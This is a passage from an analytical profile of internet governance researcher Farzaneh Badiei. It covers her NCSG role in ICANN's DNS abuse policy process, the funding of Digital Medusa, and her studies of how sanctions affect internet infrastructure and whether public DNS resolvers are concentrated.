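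Badiei joined the working group as one of two NCSG members. In April, she proposed in *Threshold* (Badiei, 2026) that the duty to check should depend on how serious the abuse was, with only monitoring for the least serious cases. She compared such cases to the theft of a pen, which wouldn't justify searching the thief's whole house. Marc Trachtenberg, who represented intellectual property owners, had already asked how a registrar could know, without doing the check, which abusive domains were likely to lead to others. His objection is a good one, because a case that looks minor may be part of a large campaign.

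In May the group asked for examples of possible harm. Badiei (2026) gave two hypothetical ones in *Examples and a note*. One is set during the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, where someone registers domains for neighbours who can't safely do so themselves. One of the domains impersonates the messaging app Telegram, and the resulting check also reveals sites that help protesters avoid the police. Once the registrar knows about those sites, the government may be able to force it to act. In the other example, a check on a phishing domain links a reproductive health provider to the organisations that support it. Badiei argued that the harm in such cases begins with the search, even if the registrar suspends nothing.

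Chris Disspain, a member from the registries' side, replied that a check would cover only a customer already tied to abuse by credible evidence. If the registrar then found something illegal under its own country's law, he said, its obligations would depend on that law. His reply is strongest where one person controls all the domains, and weaker for Badiei's examples, in which the account holder registers domains for many people, most of whom have nothing to do with the abuse.

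In the same message, she set out the NCSG's position under a separate heading. The group accepted that one abusive domain could sometimes justify a check, but wanted the search limited to what the evidence supported. In its slides for ICANN's June meeting, *DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP* (2026), the NCSG took a stricter position and asked for at least one further sign of coordinated abuse before a check became compulsory.

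#### What happens when a registrar is wrong?

Remedies for people who wrongly lose a domain were even harder to get than limits on the search. A draft in GNSO's *DNS Abuse PDP1-May18* (2026) acknowledged that existing remedies might not be clear enough, but some members thought suspensions were outside the group's remit. Others in the community wanted to deal separately with remedies for all registrants.

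At the June session, Badiei said she personally disagreed with leaving them out and that any policy should cover detection, mitigation, enforcement and remedy. But she admitted that her side was "not really winning the fight for safeguards at the moment", or the one for remedies. She planned to seek a separate policy process on remedies while still raising them in the current one.

She had invited ICANN's compliance department to explain what registrants could already do. Leticia Castillo, a senior director there, said her staff could check whether a suspension followed the registrar's terms of service but couldn't order the registrar to lift it, even if the registrar had made a mistake. In the very few mistaken suspensions her staff had seen, the registrar had restored the domain voluntarily. Registrars don't have to tell a customer why they suspended a domain or how to challenge the decision,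 although Castillo said they normally do.

She also said that complaints were rare. Her department receives almost 2,000 new complaints about DNS abuse a month, but it opened only about 34 investigations of this kind in the year before the April 2024 rules and 60 in the two years after. The yearly rate fell slightly, to 30, so these figures don't suggest that the new rules caused many more wrongful suspensions.

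Badiei asked whether registrants might not know that they could complain to ICANN. Castillo said she couldn't speculate. The numbers don't answer her question, because they count investigations rather than wrongful suspensions, and a person who learns that ICANN can't restore a domain has little reason to write to it. They also predate any duty to check linked domains. In its preparatory report, ICANN had treated the lack of data as a reason not to act on remedies, but without a proper way to complain, there may never be much data. Badiei suggested letting ICANN order a registrar to lift a suspension in some situations. She presented this as an idea for the NCSG to discuss, not as its position.

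#### The August draft

The working group published its draft rules on 18 August 2026, about six months earlier than the NCSG had forecast in its slides. The table compares these rules with the NCSG's June requests.

| Issue | NCSG, June 2026 | Draft rules, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a check | An abusive domain and a sign of coordinated abuse | One abusive domain, unless someone hijacked it |
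| How far it goes | Narrow, and never a general audit of the customer's domains | Proportionate, with a broader review allowed if the evidence justifies it |
| Data | No new data solely for the check, unless necessary | Only data the registrar can reasonably access |
| Remedies | At least a referral to the GNSO Council as a priority | No recommendation |

The NCSG got some of its privacy language into the draft. Under the draft, registrars should use as little personal data as they can and avoid assuming that one person controls every domain with something in common. But most of this is in "implementation guidance", which registrars can depart from if they have a good reason. The June draft also recommended that the Council consider remedies and transparency, but that recommendation is not among the eight in the August draft.

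According to an assessment of the draft's effect on human rights, any harm would likely be limited because a check needs evidence of abuse and must be proportionate. This doesn't answer Badiei's point about countries with weak privacy laws. The draft attributes that point to "some" members of the group.

Even so, the NCSG did not formally object. The chair recorded full consensus on 11 of the 13 items, and the only objection came from the committee that represents individual internet users. Badiei had attended 17 of the 18 meetings the group invited her to. Her side may have decided that it had got what it could at this stage and would do better in the public comments. Kubi (2026), in *Reminder*, urged NCUC members to submit theirs by 28 September.

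ICANN scheduled the group's next call for a week after that deadline (*2026-10-05 DNS Abuse Mitigation PDP1 WG*, 2026). Badiei can vote on the final report when it reaches the GNSO Council.

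## Why did she found Digital Medusa, and what does it do?

Badiei started Digital Medusa in September 2021. In her newsletter, as quoted by the directory Reletter, she wrote that she did so because people were blaming the internet for everything and over-regulating it, a trend she called "devastating" and wanted to slow down. The newsletter is free and nominally weekly, though Reletter counts only 15 issues.

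In her speaker biography for FOSDEM, a Brussels conference on open-source software, Badiei called herself a "recovering academic" who founded Digital Medusa "to petrify the enemies of a global, interoperable Internet", as Medusa's gaze turned people to stone in Greek myth. She proposed to oppose these enemies by decentralising the internet and giving smaller actors more power.

Her other biographies are more sober. According to her Lawfare biography, Digital Medusa protects "the core values of our global digital space". Just Security, which in March 2024 published an article by Badiei and Daniel Arnaudo on social media manipulation, gives the aim as "unfettered global access" to the internet and digital services. The newsletter promises "objective and alternative digital governance narratives", and her profile at The Future of Free Speech has almost the same wording. These aims are compatible,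 but it is hard for a firm that also offers advocacy to promise objectivity.

### Who pays for the work?

In her ICANN statement of interest, Badiei wrote that her clients can include technology corporations, consortiums, nonprofits and intergovernmental organisations. She described the work as consultancy, research and advocacy.

ICANN uses these statements to identify conflicts of interest. For example, a consultant who works for a registrar might have reason to prefer looser rules for registrars. The form has questions about employers, financial ties to companies with ICANN contracts, and agreements with anyone else about the person's participation. Badiei answered the last question by saying she represents the NCSG and reports back to it. She left the question about financial ties blank, which is neither a denial nor evidence of a conflict.

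So readers can learn what kinds of client Digital Medusa accepts, but not who its clients have been, what they paid or whether any of them has business at ICANN. This is partly because ICANN's form doesn't ask for a client list. Badiei's statement also looks out of date, since it leaves out her post at Vanderbilt and her place in the working group on DNS abuse.

She names the funders of her published projects. RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, paid for her research on sanctions. The Digital Infrastructure Insights Fund, whose backers include the Ford Foundation, paid for a study of the domain name system. "So no dirty company money," she said in her talk on that study, recorded in FOSDEM's *Is Big DNS Taking Over?* (2025). The remark applied only to that project. Her job at the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership,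 which ITIF lists alongside Digital Medusa, also tied her to technology companies for a time.

### Should sanctions reach the internet's infrastructure?

Shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian government asked ICANN to restrict Russia's use of the domain name system. It also asked RIPE NCC to withdraw the IP addresses of Russian network operators, which are the numbers that networks and devices use to find each other. Both refused, according to EuRepoC's *Are Internet Sanctions a Good Idea?*

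The following year, *Sanctions and the Internet report* (Badii, 2023) announced a study that RIPE NCC had commissioned from Badiei. The study, *Sanctions and the Internet*, examined how far sanctions harm people and companies that governments never meant to punish, but did not try to judge whether sanctions are good policy. Badiei used case studies and interviews with network operators, address registries, officials and banks, and then rated the effect of sanctions on four layers of the internet.

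| Layer | What it covers | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Cables and long-distance networks | Cogent and Lumen withdrew services from Russia | Medium |
| Data link | Exchange points where networks swap traffic | The London exchange found that two Russian members were under sanctions | Low |
| Network | IP addresses and the routing of traffic | RIPE NCC froze the addresses of sanctioned holders | Severe |
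| Application | Mainly domain names | US rules barred sales to people in Iran | Medium |

Each rating reflected whether another technology or provider was available, whether the law offered a way out such as a licence, how well these alternatives worked in practice, and whether outsiders suffered.

Sanctions affected the network layer most because nothing can replace an IP address. If one carrier leaves Russia, another can carry its traffic, but only the regional registries distribute addresses. In 2020 the Dutch foreign ministry confirmed that addresses count as economic resources under EU sanctions law, so RIPE NCC has to freeze them when their holder is sanctioned. The holder keeps the addresses but can't get new ones or transfer any.

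Badiei worried that the registry's records would become inaccurate as a result. Networks rely on those records to decide whose traffic to trust. If an operator buys addresses and the registry can't record the transfer, other networks may treat the operator as a hijacker.

Her evidence of actual harm is weaker than the word "severe" suggests. Most of the operators she interviewed said that sanctions hadn't disconnected anyone or disrupted business, because Russian traffic could reach Europe through Asia at a higher cost. They may have been too optimistic. In an interim article, *How Do Sanctions Impact the Internet?*, Badiei traced a similar claim to Russian state media and pointed out that China's own restrictions make it hard to exchange traffic with Chinese networks. She also contradicted herself about the records, writing in one passage of the final report that holders of frozen addresses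 can still update their entries and in another that no updates are possible.

The ratings are also crude. Within each layer, Badiei gave the same mark on all four points, so the ratings amount to one overall judgment per layer. The network layer's mark covers both IP addresses, which have no substitute, and carrying traffic, for which she listed several substitutes. She called the method experimental.

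She made a stronger case that the rules are inconsistent. The United States allowed companies to sell domain names to people in Russia and Cuba, but not to people in Iran. It kept that ban even in a 2022 licence it issued to help Iranians get online during an uprising. Some companies also did more than the law required. Pakistan's largest fixed-line operator built cables for a connection to Iran, but never used them because its equipment supplier wouldn't allow it. GitHub, where programmers share code, instead obtained its own US licence to serve developers in Iran. The general licences usually covered only personal use, which GitHub couldn't easily separate from commercial use.

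Badiei's most ambitious recommendation was to exempt at least the network layer from sanctions in every targeted country. She took aid organisations as a model. They and others lobbied for years before the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian work from its asset freezes in 2022. That exemption depends on a transaction's purpose, whereas hers would cover a whole layer of the internet regardless of who was using it.

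Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* shows the risk. The security company studied Stark Industries, a hosting company that it considers an enabler of malicious activity online. Stark stayed in business despite EU sanctions by rebranding and moving its infrastructure, and RIPE NCC did not meaningfully intervene. Badiei's exemption would protect a company like Stark as well as the providers that connect ordinary households. Limiting the exemption to networks that serve the public would solve most of this problem, but someone would have to decide which networks qualify. After Ukraine's request failed, one proposal was to create a new multistakeholder body that could impose internet sanctions by putting specific addresses on a blocklist.

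RIPE NCC had an interest in Badiei's conclusion. It was already seeking an exemption for IP addresses, as CENTR, an association of country-domain registries, had reported. It also hadn't invoiced 67 members, because banks thought their money too risky to accept. Its board had promised to take "all lawful steps" to keep serving every member. In DatacenterDynamics' *Ukraine invasion brings internet governance neutrality question into focus*, internet governance researcher Niels ten Oever called that position "very strange", and critics argued that such a promise goes further than neutrality. That interest doesn't make Badiei's argument wrong, and she disclosed the funding at the front of the report.

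### Are a few companies taking over the DNS?

When someone types a domain name, a server called a DNS resolver looks up the matching IP address. Internet providers traditionally ran their own resolvers, but Google, Cloudflare and others now offer public ones. Some providers send their customers to these to save the cost of running their own. Whoever operates a resolver can block a site by refusing to look it up.

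By share of queries, public resolvers are not taking over DNS. Badiei reported in *Is Big DNS Taking Over?* that they handled about one in five queries worldwide in 2022 and fewer than one in ten in 2024. Their use fell significantly in every region except Micronesia.

Geoff Huston makes a better argument for concern in *DNS Centrality* (2024). He works at APNIC Labs, which also supplied the data for Badiei's study. He found that Google had 68.7% of the public resolver market in February 2024, and that the top four firms together had 91.6%. A common index of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, was 49%, and Google alone accounted for about 47 points of that (0.687² ≈ 0.47). If his figures and Badiei's are comparable, Google handled less than 7% of all queries, so it dominates a small and shrinking market.

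Badiei tentatively attributed the decline to government pressure. Officials who want a site blocked often turn to internet providers, and a provider may find it cheapest to block the site in a resolver, which would give it a reason to run its own again. Huston also pointed to "EU pressure on ISPs" when he compared European figures for 2021 and 2024. But the decline was nearly worldwide, so European rules can't explain all of it, and blocking also gives users a reason to switch to a public resolver.

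She found some signs of such switching. According to her Digital Medusa slides, *Is Big DNS Taking Over?*, West African countries with less internet freedom used public resolvers more. She rightly presented this only as a correlation. Providers in those countries may be sending customers to Google because it is cheaper, in which case the figures would be weak evidence of what users want.

Her remedy was more independent resolvers running on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and use. But the providers she interviewed had few objections to open source. They more often mentioned legal liability for failing to block a site, old purchasing decisions that were hard to reverse, and the difficulty of running a large nonprofit service, none of which open-source software solves. Badiei's proposal to help operators with legal compliance fits her findings better, as does the public tracker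 of government blocking requests that she began to build.

In the conclusions to the full study, Badiei opposed censorship through the DNS but accepted that some blocking might be unavoidable. In those cases, she wanted users to see a notice explaining which authority ordered the block, on what legal basis, and how to appeal. She has asked for similar safeguards for people who lose a domain name. Blocking notices are hard to deliver because most websites are now encrypted, and a browser redirected to a substitute page will usually show a security warning instead.

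The day after her FOSDEM talk on resolvers, Badiei had a half-hour discussion slot called "Keeping the web and the Internet open for open AI developers". "Open AI" here means open AI systems, not the company OpenAI. The topic fits her wish to strengthen smaller actors.

### Digital sovereignty

In her fellowship at The Future of Free Speech, Badiei argues for rules that put human rights ahead of state control of the internet, according to her profile there. The profile lists no publications from the fellowship, but her two earlier studies contain much of the evidence for both sides.

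Her sanctions report could be used to argue for digital sovereignty. American hosting companies had long refused customers in Iran, Syria and Cuba. cPanel, an American company that makes website management software, forbade its customers anywhere in the world to serve countries under US embargo. Such restrictions give a government good reason to want its own data centres, domain registry and app stores, even if it doesn't want to censor anyone. Badiei noted that people who lose access to other domain names generally move to their country's own ending, such as .ir. Elected governments can also claim a legitimacy that Google lacks, because voters can remove them.

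Local infrastructure also gives the local government more power over its users. An Iranian who moves from a foreign host to a domestic one is less exposed to the US government but more exposed to Iran's, whose communications minister US officials had sanctioned over internet censorship. The service providers Badiei interviewed did not want a national substitute either. They told her they cared about staying connected to the global internet, even where other connections were available.

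Badiei would rather have many independent services that neither a government nor a dominant company controls. Such services would reduce the power of both, but they need steady funding and protection from legal liability. She also depends on governments more than her criticism of sovereignty might suggest, because only they can grant the sanctions exemptions she wants. In the EU, member states must unanimously approve such changes to the sanctions rules.
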